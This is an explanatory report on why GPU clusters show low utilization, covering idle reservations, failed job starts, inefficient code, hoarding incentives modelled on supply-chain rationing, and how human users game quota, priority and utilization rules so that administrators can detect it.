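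An operator can recover some fragmented capacity by moving jobs. ASI's scheduler starts a copy of a job on another server before stopping the original, and it will move up to three jobs in a chain to empty one machine. In a replay of two months of the trace, this reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20.2%. Users had marked 40% of tasks as too critical to move, so the scheduler could not fix part of the fragmentation.

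The other 60 free GPUs in the example are idle because of how the quotas work. Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to administrators setting quotas by the week or month while demand changes within hours. The usual sign is a team waiting at its limit while servers that could run its jobs are empty. A team with unused quota may not know that anyone is waiting, and it may have no way to lend its share. It might also have hoarded quota by asking for more than it needs, but you can't tell that from the scheduler's log.

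### Jobs that never start

In the example, jobs hold another 250 GPUs on which nothing has run for at least an hour. The most useful first check is whether a program is loaded. GPU memory use usually shows this, and so does power draw. Lei and colleagues recorded an L40S drawing about 35 watts with no program loaded and about 110 watts with an idle program loaded. In a separate test, power stayed high while a loaded program sat inactive for up to 34 minutes.

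If no program is loaded, the job may not have started properly. After the scheduler assigns it a GPU, a job still has to download its software image, start its container and prepare its runtime, and any of these steps can fail. When one does, the cluster's software never reports the container as ready. In the example, 60 GPUs are in this state.

Zhang and Liao found that 52.70% of execution records on ASI never became ready. That doesn't mean half of Alibaba's GPUs were stuck, because 78% of records request exactly one GPU and most are short. About 80% are offline inference, and 83% are low priority. Large training runs rarely fail this way. Among training records, 91.6% became ready, compared with 42.4% for offline inference.

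Jobs that never become ready can be a large share of records but a tiny share of GPU-hours. Suppose nine single-GPU jobs each hold a GPU for 25 minutes and fail before becoming ready, while one eight-GPU training run works for 100 hours. The failed jobs make up nine of the ten records but less than 4 of about 804 GPU-hours, or under 0.5%.

Zhang and Liao also report that jobs that never became ready held 43.64% of the cluster's GPUs. This isn't the missing capacity figure, because it comes from a simulation in which they fed historical jobs into three model clusters, two of them synthetic, with demand between one and two and a half times the number of GPUs. They also weighted each job by the GPUs it requested but not by how long it held them. The result is useful for comparing scheduling policies, but not for estimating how much of ASI was stuck on an average day.

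Failed starts are not hoarding, because the owner is trying to run something. Some of ASI's low-priority jobs may also have lost their GPUs to high-priority jobs before becoming ready, which would leave the same record. Zhang and Liao's figure leaves out users who voluntarily lent out their GPUs, so lending does not explain it.

Failures on ASI were also concentrated on particular machines far more than chance would explain. A manager who finds the same pattern should check those machines first. Some machines may have more failures because they receive mostly failure-prone jobs, so the manager should compare similar jobs on different machines.

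### Running jobs that use their GPUs lightly

The 600 active GPUs in the example run at half their capacity, which loses the equivalent of 300 GPUs. This is the largest single part of the gap, and most of it probably comes from how people write their programs.

The most detailed evidence comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study on Low GPU Utilization of Deep Learning Jobs* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2024) covers a random sample of 400 jobs that developers submitted to an internal platform over ten days in August 2021. All had finished successfully with an average GPU utilization of 50% or less. Two researchers independently examined each job's code, logs and monitoring data, and they matched dips in GPU use to the lines of code running at the time. They found 706 separate problems and agreed closely on the causes.

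Data handling caused 46.03% of the problems. The most common fault in this group was slow transfer of data from the server's main memory to the GPU, which made up 27.90% of all problems. Another 45.18% involved the model. In 25.64% of cases, the developer had chosen a poor batch size, which is the number of examples the GPU processes at once. In one such job, utilization of the eight GPUs mostly fluctuated between 10% and 40% because the batches were too small. A further 16.43% came from inefficient checkpointing, where the GPUs wait while the job saves its state to remote storage.

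Small changes to code or scripts could fix 84.99% of the problems. In tests on two well-known models, the fixes made jobs up to 7.5 times as fast for one model and up to nearly four times as fast for the other. These are best cases, but they suggest that some teams could gain more by making better use of the GPUs they have than by getting a larger quota.

Gao and colleagues designed the study to find faults in code, so it can't show how common hoarding was. They left out jobs that were still running, had failed or had been stopped, which would exclude most abandoned sessions. The stopped jobs may also have been the least efficient. In Microsoft's earlier Philly trace, Jeon and colleagues found a median utilization of 34% for 16-GPU jobs that users had stopped, compared with 45% for those that finished. One of the 15 categories in Gao and colleagues' study, "Unreleased Job", sounds closer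 to an idle reservation, but it must be small, because data and model problems together account for 91% of the total.

Lei and colleagues used hardware measurements to examine the ten seconds before each of 4.6 million pauses in running jobs. In 48% of cases, the GPU had just been exchanging a lot of data with the rest of its server, and in 17% the server had been using the network heavily. In another 33%, the GPU had only been computing before it stopped, as happens when a service answers a request and waits for the next. These are only correlations, but they agree with what Gao and colleagues found about data by reading the code on a different cluster.

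Most pauses are too short to reclaim. Sheinberg and colleagues describe a 16-GPU job at Princeton that ran for 12 hours with its GPUs stopping for one second in every seven, at the same rhythm as its network traffic. Another program could have used that time only by sharing the GPUs, and a manager who took them away would have stopped a job that was working normally.

Teams in the active group can also be hoarding. A team might request eight GPUs for work that needs two and spread the work thinly across them, or run a meaningless program to keep its readings up. Light use therefore doesn't rule out hoarding, but it makes a code fault the first thing to check.

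### Notebooks left open

A notebook is an interactive page where a developer writes code and runs it one piece at a time. On many platforms, its session holds a GPU the whole time it is open. An idle notebook appears as an interactive session with long periods of inactivity and few or no bursts of activity.

In *NotebookOS*, Carver, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured such sessions on Adobe's internal AI platform. Readings taken every 15 seconds between June and August 2021 showed that reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time. Nearly 70% of the GPUs did no work at any point in the session that reserved them. About three-quarters of sessions used their GPUs at most 5% of the time.

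Much of this follows from how people write code. Half of users' tasks took two minutes or less, and the median gap between one task and the next was five minutes. A developer who runs a two-minute test, reads the result for five minutes and changes a line is working the whole time, but the GPU is idle for most of it. Carver and colleagues add that users have to shut sessions down themselves, and many leave them open until the provider reclaims the GPU. They cite another source for this and did not measure it.

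Adobe's figures are five years old and come from a team that built a system to solve the problem. They also cover only interactive work, so they should not be applied to a whole cluster. They do show that notebooks are normally idle, and that you can infer very little about a user from a short idle period.

The time since a session's last task suggests why it is idle. On Adobe's platform, three-quarters of the gaps between tasks were eight minutes or less, so a user who hasn't run a task for an hour has probably gone to do something else. After three days, the user has probably forgotten the session or is keeping it on purpose. In the example, notebooks inactive for at least an hour hold 110 GPUs.

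### Spare capacity for peaks and failures

GPUs held as defensive headroom usually look different from those held by a forgotten notebook. They belong to a named service whose traffic rises and falls, and their memory is full because the model is loaded. A failover replica, a spare copy that takes over if the main service fails, may receive no requests for months.

Alibaba's users told Li and colleagues that they held spare GPUs for daily traffic peaks, failover and special events. The times at which they lent GPUs to other jobs partly support the first reason. Users of ASI can mark a high-priority task as "Standby" to lend its GPUs temporarily to low-priority jobs in return for a rebate. The amount lent rose every night and peaked at about 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. If the chart counts GPU-hours for each hour, that is about 10,000 GPUs, or 6% of the fleet. Lending GPUs at midnight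 and taking them back in the morning is consistent with needing them for daytime traffic.

The lending is weaker evidence about the other two reasons, failures and special events, because neither can be inferred from a daily cycle. The figure also includes only GPUs whose owners chose to lend them. Owners who kept theirs overnight may have had a good reason, or may not have wanted the trouble of lending them.

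A manager can check the size of a service's failover capacity by calculating how many GPUs the service needs. If it needs P GPUs at its peak, runs at n sites, and has to survive the loss of any one of them, the remaining sites must be able to carry the whole load. Each site then needs P ÷ (n − 1) GPUs, and the total is n × P ÷ (n − 1). With two sites, the total is twice the peak requirement, so half the GPUs are spare even at peak. With three sites, it is one and a half times the peak requirement.

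In the example, a search service peaks at 50 GPUs and keeps 50 replicas ready in another building, which matches the formula for two sites. If its highest peak had been 20, 30 of those replicas would be unnecessary for failover. The peak should come from a year of records where possible, since a single week is unlikely to include the busiest day.

### Adding up the example

The 700 missing GPU-equivalents now fall into seven groups:

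| Cause | GPUs or equivalent | Share of the gap (rounded) | Could it hide hoarding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light use in running jobs | 300 | 43% | Only if a team inflates its request or fakes activity |
| Idle notebooks | 110 | 16% | Yes, if the user keeps one to avoid queueing again |
| Fragmentation | 90 | 13% | No |
| Jobs that never started | 60 | 9% | No |
| Other teams' unused quota | 60 | 9% | Yes, if a team's quota exceeds its needs |
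| Failover replicas | 50 | 7% | Yes, if there are more than the plan requires |
| No explanation found | 30 | 4% | Yes |

The 30 GPUs with no explanation are the clearest candidates for hoarding, and they make up about 4% of the gap. Some of the GPUs in notebooks, unused quota and failover replicas could also be hoarded. If all of these GPUs were hoarded, the total would be 250, or 36% of the gap. Even then, a manager who read the 30% headline as evidence of hoarding would be wrong about most of the missing capacity.

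Checking the queue can shorten the list further, since most jobs may accept only one model of GPU, as on ASI. If 12 of the 30 unexplained GPUs are an older model that no waiting job will accept, taking them back would help nobody, which leaves 18 on the list.

The order of the checks affects the result because one idle GPU can fit several categories. For example, a GPU reserved for a notebook whose container crashed at startup could count as a notebook or as a failed start. The manager should set the order in advance and check for failed starts first, because the cluster's software records their cause directly.

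### How the answer moves with the threshold

The example counts a GPU as idle after one hour without activity. The table shows how the same hypothetical week might look with a shorter or longer minimum:

| | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that never started | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Notebooks | 150 | 110 | 50 |
| Failover replicas | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pauses in running jobs | 20 | 0 | 0 |
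| No explanation found | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| **Total allocated but idle** | **330** | **250** | **130** |
| Active GPUs | 520 | 600 | 720 |
| Mean SM utilization of active GPUs | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| Cluster's compute use | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Overall utilization stays at 30% whatever the idle threshold, because the cluster did the same work. The threshold only changes which GPUs count as idle rather than lightly used. A ten-minute threshold gives 330 idle GPUs, while a one-day threshold gives 130 and lower utilization for the rest, so someone can make the idle problem look larger or smaller by choosing the threshold.

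A long minimum also causes mistakes. With a 24-hour minimum, 50 GPUs count as active even though their jobs failed to start. The container's status is a better way to identify failed starts because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Published measurements of idle time also fall as the minimum idle period gets longer. On their university cluster, Lei and colleagues found that GPUs with a program loaded were idle 23.77% of the time with a one-second minimum, 19.17% with five seconds and 15.6% with ten. A manager would use a much longer minimum, so the share of time that another job could have used is smaller still.

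The activity cut-off can matter as much as the duration. ASI's generative models in live service typically use 5% of a GPU's compute capacity, so a 10% cut-off would count many of them as idle while they were answering customers, whereas a 1% cut-off would count few. The request log is worth checking for any service whose normal load is close to the cut-off, because it shows directly whether the service is in use.

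Running the attribution with at least two minimum durations and two activity levels shows which GPUs count as idle under every setting, and it is sensible to concentrate on those. In the example, the 20 GPUs still unexplained after 24 hours are a better place to start than the 40 that appear after ten minutes.

### What only the owner can settle

Some cases remain unclear whatever threshold is used. Gao and colleagues had the source code, logs and monitoring data for every job they studied, but still had to contact the people who submitted the more complicated ones. A cluster manager usually has less information.

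A user may be keeping an idle notebook open for a deadline next week. A large job that hasn't started may be waiting for a colleague to upload data. A team may hold a spare replica for a product launch that no one else knows about. A team whose quota is mostly unused may be between projects or may have asked for twice what it needs.

The conversation works better if the manager asks for details that can be checked later, such as the launch date, the highest load in the past year, the date of the last failover test and the date the team expects to release the GPUs. An answer like "We need it for peaks" could apply to almost any reservation. If the launch date passes and the GPUs are still idle, the manager has a better reason to ask again than low utilization alone would give. Owners may also mention something that monitoring would not show, for instance that nobody told them the project had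 ended.

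## Why teams keep capacity they are not using

Some teams hold idle GPUs because they have forgotten about them. Others keep them on purpose, and for many of those teams this is sensible. A team that gives up its GPUs is the only one that has to wait to get them back, while other teams benefit from using them.

### The hold-or-release calculation

Suppose a team has finished one training run and expects to start another later. Keeping its GPUs through the gap costs less than releasing them if

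G × r × 24 × T < p × W × D.

On the left, G is the number of GPUs, r is the hourly price the team pays for each, and T is the number of days they will sit idle. On the right, p is the chance that the team will need them again, W is the number of days it would wait to get them back, and D is the cost of each day of delay.

Eight GPUs at $3 an hour each cost $576 a day. If a team is certain to need them again, would wait two days to get them back, and loses $4,000 for each day of delay, releasing them costs $8,000. That equals the cost of 13.9 idle days, so the team should keep its GPUs through any gap of up to about two weeks. A two-day wait is realistic, since it was the median for multi-GPU jobs in the Princeton data that Sheinberg and colleagues collected.

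The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Longest gap worth holding through |
|---|---|
| No change | 14 days |
| The team has only a 50% chance of needing the GPUs again | 7 days |
| Delay costs $1,000 a day, because the engineers have other work | 3.5 days |
| The wait is 101 seconds | 12 minutes |
| The wait is 60 days | 417 days |
| Nobody bills the team | No limit |

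In Alibaba's ASI cluster, 90% of high-priority tasks started within 101 seconds. A team that trusted this figure would have no reason to keep GPUs overnight just to avoid the queue. If the wait were two months, the same team would hold its GPUs for more than a year.

Few teams know how long they would wait to get GPUs back after releasing them. According to *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026), operators cannot predict whether a job will wait minutes or hours. If nine waits in ten last ten minutes and the tenth lasts ten days, the typical wait is ten minutes, but the average is about one day, which justifies holding GPUs for a week. A manager who wants teams to release GPUs therefore has to shorten the worst waits, because a short median wait won't reassure them.

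Teams estimate for themselves how much a delay would hurt them, and the harm is easy to exaggerate. A good way to check the estimate is to ask what the engineers would do during the wait. The harm also depends on timing, since a two-day delay that doesn't matter in March may ruin a product launch in November.

If nobody bills the team, the left side of the formula is zero, and the team is better off keeping its GPUs whenever there is any chance of needing them and any wait to get them back. The only remaining deterrent might be a fairshare rule that counts held GPUs as recent use, or a manager who objects.

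The calculation applies to quota as well as to running jobs. For quota, the wait is the time it takes to get a new allocation approved. On many clusters, unused quota costs its owner nothing.

### The rationing game

Teams also have a reason to ask for more than they need. If an administrator divides 100 GPUs between two teams in proportion to their requests, and each team needs 60, either team can get a larger share by requesting more than 60 while the other's request stays the same.

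| Team A asks for | Team B asks for | A gets | B gets | Recorded demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| 90 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 150 |
| 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 180 |

When both teams ask for 90, neither is better off than if both had been honest. But if only one team goes back to asking for 60, it gets just 40 GPUs. A team has to ask for 135 to get its 60 GPUs when the other asks for 90. Each team does best by asking for one and a half times what the other requests, so requests keep growing until some limit stops them. An administrator who believes the recorded demand of 180 will think the cluster is 80 GPUs short, when the real shortfall is 20.

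Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, analysed a game in which retailers order from a manufacturer with uncertain output. When orders exceed output, each retailer gets a share in proportion to its order. If supply were unlimited, a retailer's best order would cover its demand with probability s ÷ (s + h), where s is the cost of being one unit short and h is the cost of having one unit left over. Lee and colleagues proved that retailers who may face rationing order at least that much, and normally more. Their orders don't grow without limit, because the manufacturer may have enough to fill them all, and each retailer would then have to pay for its surplus.

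*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997) describes what happened when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer. Resellers' orders surged, and the company couldn't tell which orders reflected real customers. Many resellers cancelled their orders once the rationing ended. The extra stock and unnecessary production capacity cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars.

GPU clusters differ from this model in ways that can make inflation more or less likely. Schedulers usually start whole jobs in order of priority and don't divide the cluster in proportion to requests, so asking for more GPUs makes a job wait longer. Inflation is more likely when people negotiate quotas, such as when a manager cuts every team's annual request by the same percentage. A team can also normally return excess quota whenever it likes, while a retailer may be stuck with unsold printers. Lee and colleagues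 list such free returns among the causes of inflated orders.

When goods are scarce, a supplier can discourage inflated orders by rationing according to past sales instead of current orders. The equivalent for a cluster is to ration by past GPU use, which is easier to fake than sales because a team can run a program that does nothing useful.

Teams may hoard capacity even when the allocation rule doesn't reward exaggerated requests. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 73 Chinese hypermarkets that ordered from one distribution centre. The centre filled orders in the sequence it received them, and its staff usually filled each one completely or not at all, so overstating its needs would only bring a store goods it didn't want. Yet the stores ordered more often when the centre's stock ran low, because they expected it to run out later and wanted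 extra goods before then. On a GPU cluster, strict first-come, first-served allocation would stop teams from padding their requests as a bargaining tactic, but it would not stop them from taking GPUs early and keeping them.

### Google's users and their quota

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes this kind of overbuying among teams that pay for their capacity. Borg runs Google's applications on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Users buy quota as amounts of processor, memory and disk at a given priority, typically for a period of months, and Borg rejects any job that exceeds its user's quota.

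Google encourages users to buy only the quota they need, but many buy more to protect themselves from shortages if their application gains users. Verma and colleagues don't report how many users overbuy or by how much.

Google responded by selling more low-priority quota than its machines can supply. At the lowest priority, every user has unlimited quota, although jobs may have to wait for room. Google sells production quota, the high-priority kind, only up to the capacity of the machines, so a user who has bought it can expect a job to run.

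Suppose a cluster has 1,000 units of capacity, and teams have bought production quota for all 1,000 but use only 600. If Google sold no other quota, Borg would reject everyone else's jobs while 400 units sat idle. With low-priority quota, other teams can use the 400, and Borg stops their jobs when the teams with production quota need the capacity.

Overselling makes overbuying less harmful because the machines stay busy, but owners still keep extra quota as insurance. Overselling doesn't help a team that needs guaranteed capacity after others have bought it all. That team can get it only if someone buys more machines or other teams return unused quota.

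The arrangement also works better for the processors and memory that Verma and colleagues discuss than for GPUs. Borg can slow down a task that uses too much processor time without stopping it, but a preempted GPU training job loses its unsaved work.

### Other reasons to hold

Some people who request capacity never see what it costs. Debo Ray, founder of the cloud infrastructure company DevZero, told TechNewsWorld that the team that sets resource requests doesn't pay the cloud bill, so nobody goes back to trim them (*FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle*). He described clusters with 96 allocated GPUs at 23% utilization, where 31 copies of a service sat idle for 22 hours a day. Ray has a commercial interest in the problem, and his figures are anecdotal.

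Not being charged for capacity can't be the whole explanation, since Google's users buy their quota and still buy too much. Alibaba also bills for the resources each job requests, according to Li and colleagues, and its departments still reserve GPUs that sit idle for long periods. The engineer who writes the request may never see the department's bill, but a department that does see it may still decide the spare capacity is worth the money.

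A team may also keep idle capacity for fear that a shortage will delay a launch. In early 2024, some staff in Amazon's retail division went months without GPUs, which held up launches in e-commerce and logistics, according to Data Center Dynamics, which cites internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Throughout the second half of that year, the division was short of more than 1,000 P5 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. A team that had one of those servers would have had good reason to keep it through several idle months. The article doesn't mention anyone doing so, and an Amazon spokesperson has since said that the company has ample capacity.

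Waits like that begin with suppliers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the company's constraints to chips from outside partners, power, and parts such as motherboards. Cluster administrators cannot shorten those waits by changing the scheduler. If an organisation needs six months to buy a server, a team that releases one can lose it for the rest of the project.

Users also pad requests to protect running jobs. Borg normally stops a task that tries to use more memory than it requested, so users ask for more than they expect to use. Verma and colleagues report that some users once inflated their requests so that their tasks would share a machine with fewer others that could slow them down. A few asked for machines of their own. Jobs on GPU clusters already tend to get whole GPUs, so avoiding slowdowns from other tasks is probably a weaker motive there.

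Finally, a team may keep idle GPUs to protect next year's budget. If finance bases each budget on the previous year's spending, a team that releases its GPUs in October and spends $300,000 of its $400,000 may get only $300,000 next year. If the team can't carry over the unspent $100,000, it loses nothing by keeping the GPUs until December. This motive is plausible, but Alibaba's users didn't mention it, and a manager should check the organisation's budget rules before assuming that it applies.

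### The case for holding

The formula from the supply-chain model shows why a well-run team will often have idle GPUs. If an unused GPU costs a team $72 a day and a missing one costs it $500, the team should hold enough GPUs to cover its needs on 500 ÷ (500 + 72), or 87%, of days. On most of those days, it will have some to spare. A team could avoid both shortages and idle GPUs only if its demand were perfectly steady.

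Verma and colleagues write that Google deliberately leaves significant spare capacity on its clusters for growth, load spikes, machine failures, hardware upgrades and rare unexpected events. A team that runs a live service faces most of the same risks on a smaller scale.

Holding idle capacity may also be better for the organisation. If the holder would lose $4,000 for each day of delay and the waiting jobs could be put off until next week at no cost, the GPUs are more valuable to the holder even while they are idle. In a cloud account with plenty of available machines and a high enough limit, a team that pays for spare servers may not delay anybody.

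A team that releases its GPUs while others keep theirs gets little in return. Other teams take the few GPUs it frees, and its later jobs wait in a queue about as long as before. Asking one team to release GPUs voluntarily is therefore a weak policy, even if every team would gain from a rule that bound them all.

### What one team's insurance costs the others

The holder's calculation leaves out the people in the queue. Suppose another team has a job that could use the eight GPUs and loses $1,000 for each day it waits. If the organisation owns the cluster, the $576 a day only moves between its departments, so the organisation has to weigh the $8,000 the holder loses by releasing the GPUs against the $1,000 a day the other team loses if the holder keeps them.

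Holding idle GPUs is worthwhile for the organisation for up to eight days, but for the team holding them it is worthwhile for up to 14. In a 12-day gap, the holder saves $1,088 by keeping its GPUs, while the organisation loses $12,000 to avoid a delay that would cost $8,000. The organisation ends up $4,000 worse off even though both teams are acting sensibly.

Separate reserves also take more GPUs in total than a shared one would. Suppose ten teams each keep eight spare GPUs, 80 in all, and each needs its spares on one day in ten. If those days fall independently, more than three teams will need their spares at once on about 1.3% of days, or roughly five days a year. A shared reserve of 24 GPUs would be enough on all other days, leaving 56 for the queue.

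The shared reserve of 24 is based on the assumption that teams' demands are independent. Teams that share a conference deadline or a holiday shopping peak will all need their spares at the same time, and the reserve would be too small on those days. An organisation has to check whether its teams' past peaks coincided before it pools their spares.

Production jobs on Google's Borg clusters reserve resources for rare spikes and seldom use them, so Borg runs less urgent work on the unused part. Verma and colleagues calculated that separate clusters for the two kinds of work would need 20–30% more machines in the median case, and that giving each of the largest users their own cluster would take 20–150% more. Google based these tests on the jobs present at one moment, so much of the second figure reflects how hard it is to fit jobs into smaller clusters. A manager could not use it to estimate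 what ten private GPU reserves cost.

How much one team's idle reserve hurts other teams depends heavily on whether they can use it. On ASI, low-priority jobs use much of the spare capacity, which helps explain the short waits there. The university cluster that Wang and colleagues studied had no such lending, and its queues were long.

### Whether scarcity and hoarding feed each other

A small shortage could grow into a large one if long waits make teams hold GPUs and the held GPUs lengthen the waits. In the hold-or-release calculation, each extra day of waiting adds about seven days to the longest gap worth holding through ($4,000 ÷ $576). When the wait rises from two days to three, that limit rises from about 14 days to 21, and teams keep GPUs they would previously have released.

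Whether the wait stops growing depends on how much it increases when the limit rises. Suppose the average wait grows by 0.05 days for each day added to the limit. A one-day increase in the wait then causes a further increase of about a third of a day, followed by smaller and smaller ones, and the wait ends up about 1.5 days longer than it started. If the wait instead grows by 0.15 days for each day added, each increase causes a slightly larger one, and the wait keeps growing until teams have no more idle GPUs to keep. The published GPU traces don't measure this effect, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

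The clearest evidence that scarcity leads to hoarding comes from the Chinese hypermarkets. Bray and colleagues followed 3,251 store-product combinations between April 2011 and December 2014. The stores could see how much stock the distribution centre had left. On a normal day, a store had a 9.6% chance of ordering a given product. When the centre's stock of that product was in its lowest tenth, the chance rose to 12.8%, an increase of about a third. The pattern appeared in 60 of the 61 stores with enough data.

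The stores had reason to worry, because the centre filled only 36% of orders when stock was that low, compared with 95% otherwise. Bray and colleagues estimate that the rush to stock up increased their measures of how much shipments swing relative to sales by 6% to 19%. They call this the first hard evidence of ration gaming, 22 years after the theory appeared. The effect accounts for only about a tenth of the swings, which suggests that hoarding made shortages worse without being their main cause. Its size may not carry over to a cluster, because GPUs, unlike groceries, can be reused.

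Customers in other industries have inflated their orders during shortages. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* describes Apple's customers cancelling inflated orders as soon as scarce products became available. Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, attributes more than $2.5 billion in inventory write-offs at Cisco, the network equipment maker, to inflated orders from retailers. He used simulated supply chains to study how retailers' individually sensible decisions can reinforce a shortage. These cases show that scarcity can create demand that later disappears, but not how often this happens, because people write about the disasters.

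For GPUs, the claim that hoarding and scarcity reinforce each other comes mostly from vendors. Cast AI, which sells software that automates Kubernetes cluster management, examined about 23,000 clusters and reported average GPU utilization of 5%. TechNewsWorld and TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* both repeat its argument that long lead times encourage hoarding, which worsens scarcity and raises prices. The two articles rely on the same Cast AI report, so they count as one source.

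Cast AI's evidence for the loop is that AWS raised the price of its H200 Capacity Blocks by 15% in January 2026, citing supply and demand. Growth in useful work would also raise prices, and neither article describes any attempt to separate the two causes. Low utilization doesn't settle the question either, because a GPU in live service can show 5% utilization and still be needed. TechRadar's statement that organisations pay for about 20 times the GPU capacity their workloads use restates the 5% figure. It doesn't mean that they could return 19 of every 20 GPUs.

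Evidence from individual operators supports parts of the loop. Fear of shortages led to overbuying at Google, and quota sat idle while jobs waited at Wang and colleagues' university. Confirming the whole loop would require following one cluster over time to see whether teams hold GPUs longer after waits increase and release them sooner after waits fall. The end of the shortage at Amazon's retail division is not a clear test, because in July 2024 the division also began to share GPUs through a central platform that can take them back for more urgent projects. A change in teams' behaviour could have come from either the new supply or the new rules.

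When Hewlett-Packard stopped rationing printers, customers cancelled orders, and a manager can look for the same sign in a cluster. If the cluster adds 200 GPUs and teams soon withdraw requests for 300, they were probably holding much of the earlier demand as insurance. The shortage was real if teams fill the new GPUs with work and the queue remains.

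## How quota, priority and utilization rules are gamed

A scheduler works from the number of GPUs requested, a job's time limit, a priority label and a utilization reading, with no record of what a team needs. Anyone who can easily change one of these inputs can move up the queue or keep a GPU without needing it any more than before. Some users do this on purpose. Others produce the same data because they guessed badly or were being careful, and for several of the rules below there is better evidence for these explanations than for deliberate gaming.

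### Separate quotas for separate kinds of task

Hadoop is open-source software for processing large datasets on many servers. It runs map tasks, which each transform a piece of the input, and reduce tasks, which combine the results. Each server used to have a fixed number of slots for each kind of task.

*Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, the slides for a 2011 paper by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a cloud provider with separate quotas for map and reduce slots. Some users found out that the map quota was low, so they put their map work into reduce tasks. The slides include no figures on how many users did this or how it affected others, so the case is an anecdote. In a job log, it would probably show up as unusually long reduce tasks that read raw input, in jobs with almost no map phase.

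Raising the map quota would have helped only until the mix of work changed again. Ending the division between map and reduce slots was a more lasting fix. InfoQ (2011) reported that a redesign of Hadoop would replace these fixed slots, and listed this as a way to improve utilization.

Administrators of GPU clusters may give interactive sessions their own quota so that developers don't have to queue behind large training jobs. If that quota has room and the batch queue is long, a user could open a session and start a three-day training run in it. An idle check wouldn't flag the GPU, because it is busy. A session that computes steadily through the night is a sign of this. A limit on session length would stop most of it, but would also interrupt developers who keep a session open for good reasons.

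### Padded run-time limits

There is much better evidence on padded time limits, because supercomputing centres have studied them for more than 20 years. Users at these centres usually state how long a job will run, and the scheduler uses that estimate for backfilling, which means starting a small job ahead of its turn in a gap where it fits. Suppose the job at the head of the queue needs 16 GPUs and has to wait four hours for them, while eight GPUs are free. The scheduler can start an eight-GPU job in the gap if its limit is four hours or less. An eight-GPU job that takes two hours but has a 24-hour limit has to wait.

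Schedulers also kill jobs that reach their limit, which pushes users to pad their runtime estimates. Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001), in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, note that a low estimate may get a job killed, while a high one may lengthen its wait and use up more of the owner's quota. Padding is therefore an odd kind of gaming, because it protects the run but can only hurt the job's place in the queue.

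Padded runtime requests are easy to spot in a job log because people choose round numbers. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, in *Modeling User Runtime Estimates*, found that, in logs from several supercomputers, half of the jobs used just five estimates and about 90% used 20. The longest permitted time was always popular. At the Cornell Theory Center, 24% of jobs requested the maximum of 18 hours. About 60% of the centre's jobs requested more than an hour, but only about 40% ran that long.

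The average accuracy of requested time limits is a poor test for padding, because a job that runs for 17 hours under an 18-hour cap will appear at least 94% accurate even if the user requested the full 18 hours. An administrator should look instead at short jobs with long time limits.

Tsafrir and colleagues think that most users who request the maximum either can't predict the run time or want to "play it safe". Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) removed the threat that jobs would be killed for running over their requested time, and offered users a tangible reward for accuracy. About half of the users gave a better estimate, but average accuracy hardly improved. It should have improved a lot if most users had known the right figure and withheld it. Some of the padding was caution, but much of the rest seems to have come from users not knowing how long their jobs would run.

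The same is true of requests for memory and processors. According to *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling*, which uses a 2,200-server Yahoo cluster as its example, users must request enough to cover the largest task's peak usage. Many create their jobs with tools that hide the details, so they accept a default or guess high.

Mu'alem and Feitelson were surprised to find that, in simulations, schedulers performed better with padded run-time estimates than with accurate ones. Other researchers went on to suggest that schedulers should double users' estimates. But simulations usually pad estimates by multiplying each job's true run time by a random factor, so a one-hour job still looks longer than a one-minute job. Real users often give both jobs the same round number, so the scheduler can no longer put the short one first. Tsafrir and colleagues found that schedulers did worse with real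 estimates than with simulated ones. They add that backfilling would nearly stop if every job asked for the maximum run time.

Punishing users for bad run-time estimates won't help them estimate better if they don't know how long their jobs will take. A better approach is for the scheduler to predict run times from each user's past jobs and use the stated limit only to decide when to kill a job. Tsafrir and colleagues report that such predictions improved performance dramatically in a separate study. They also explain that the user's own limit has to stay because it guarantees that the system won't kill the job any earlier.

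### Everything marked high priority

If a high-priority label protects a job from preemption and has no drawback for the user, every user has reason to choose it. Once they all do, the label no longer helps the scheduler choose between jobs. Li and colleagues found that 99.6% of development jobs on Alibaba's ASI cluster ran at high priority. A manager who saw only that figure might suspect developers of abusing the label.

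Users may have given those sessions high priority to protect unsaved work, and the rest of the data supports this explanation. Departments run 98.6% of their offline inference at the cheaper low priority, which they would not do if they were marking everything as urgent. Some sessions may still deserve a lower priority.

A better way to find misuse is to check which high-priority jobs could survive an interruption. A high-priority training run that saves its state every ten minutes and has no deadline is more likely to be mislabeled than a developer's session. Operators usually respond by charging for the high-priority label, as Alibaba does, or by limiting the amount of high-priority quota, as Google does on Borg.

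Low-priority users on ASI may be able to keep their jobs from being stopped as often by saving checkpoints less frequently. The scheduler stops the jobs that would lose the least unsaved work, and users set their own checkpoint interval. Suppose two jobs each use eight GPUs, and one saves every ten minutes while the other saves every two hours. At a random moment, the first would lose 0.67 GPU-hours on average and the second would lose eight, so the scheduler will nearly always stop the first.

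Li and colleagues report no sign of this gaming, and it is risky because a job that the scheduler stops anyway loses more work. An operator who copies the rule could reduce the temptation by capping the lost time counted for each job at, say, ten minutes.

### Utilization targets and idle timers

In the other anecdote in Ghodsi and colleagues' slides, a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could ensure a certain level of utilization, such as 80%. Users raised their measured utilization by adding busy loops, code that repeats a pointless calculation. For a team at 50%, writing a loop was much easier than finding more work.

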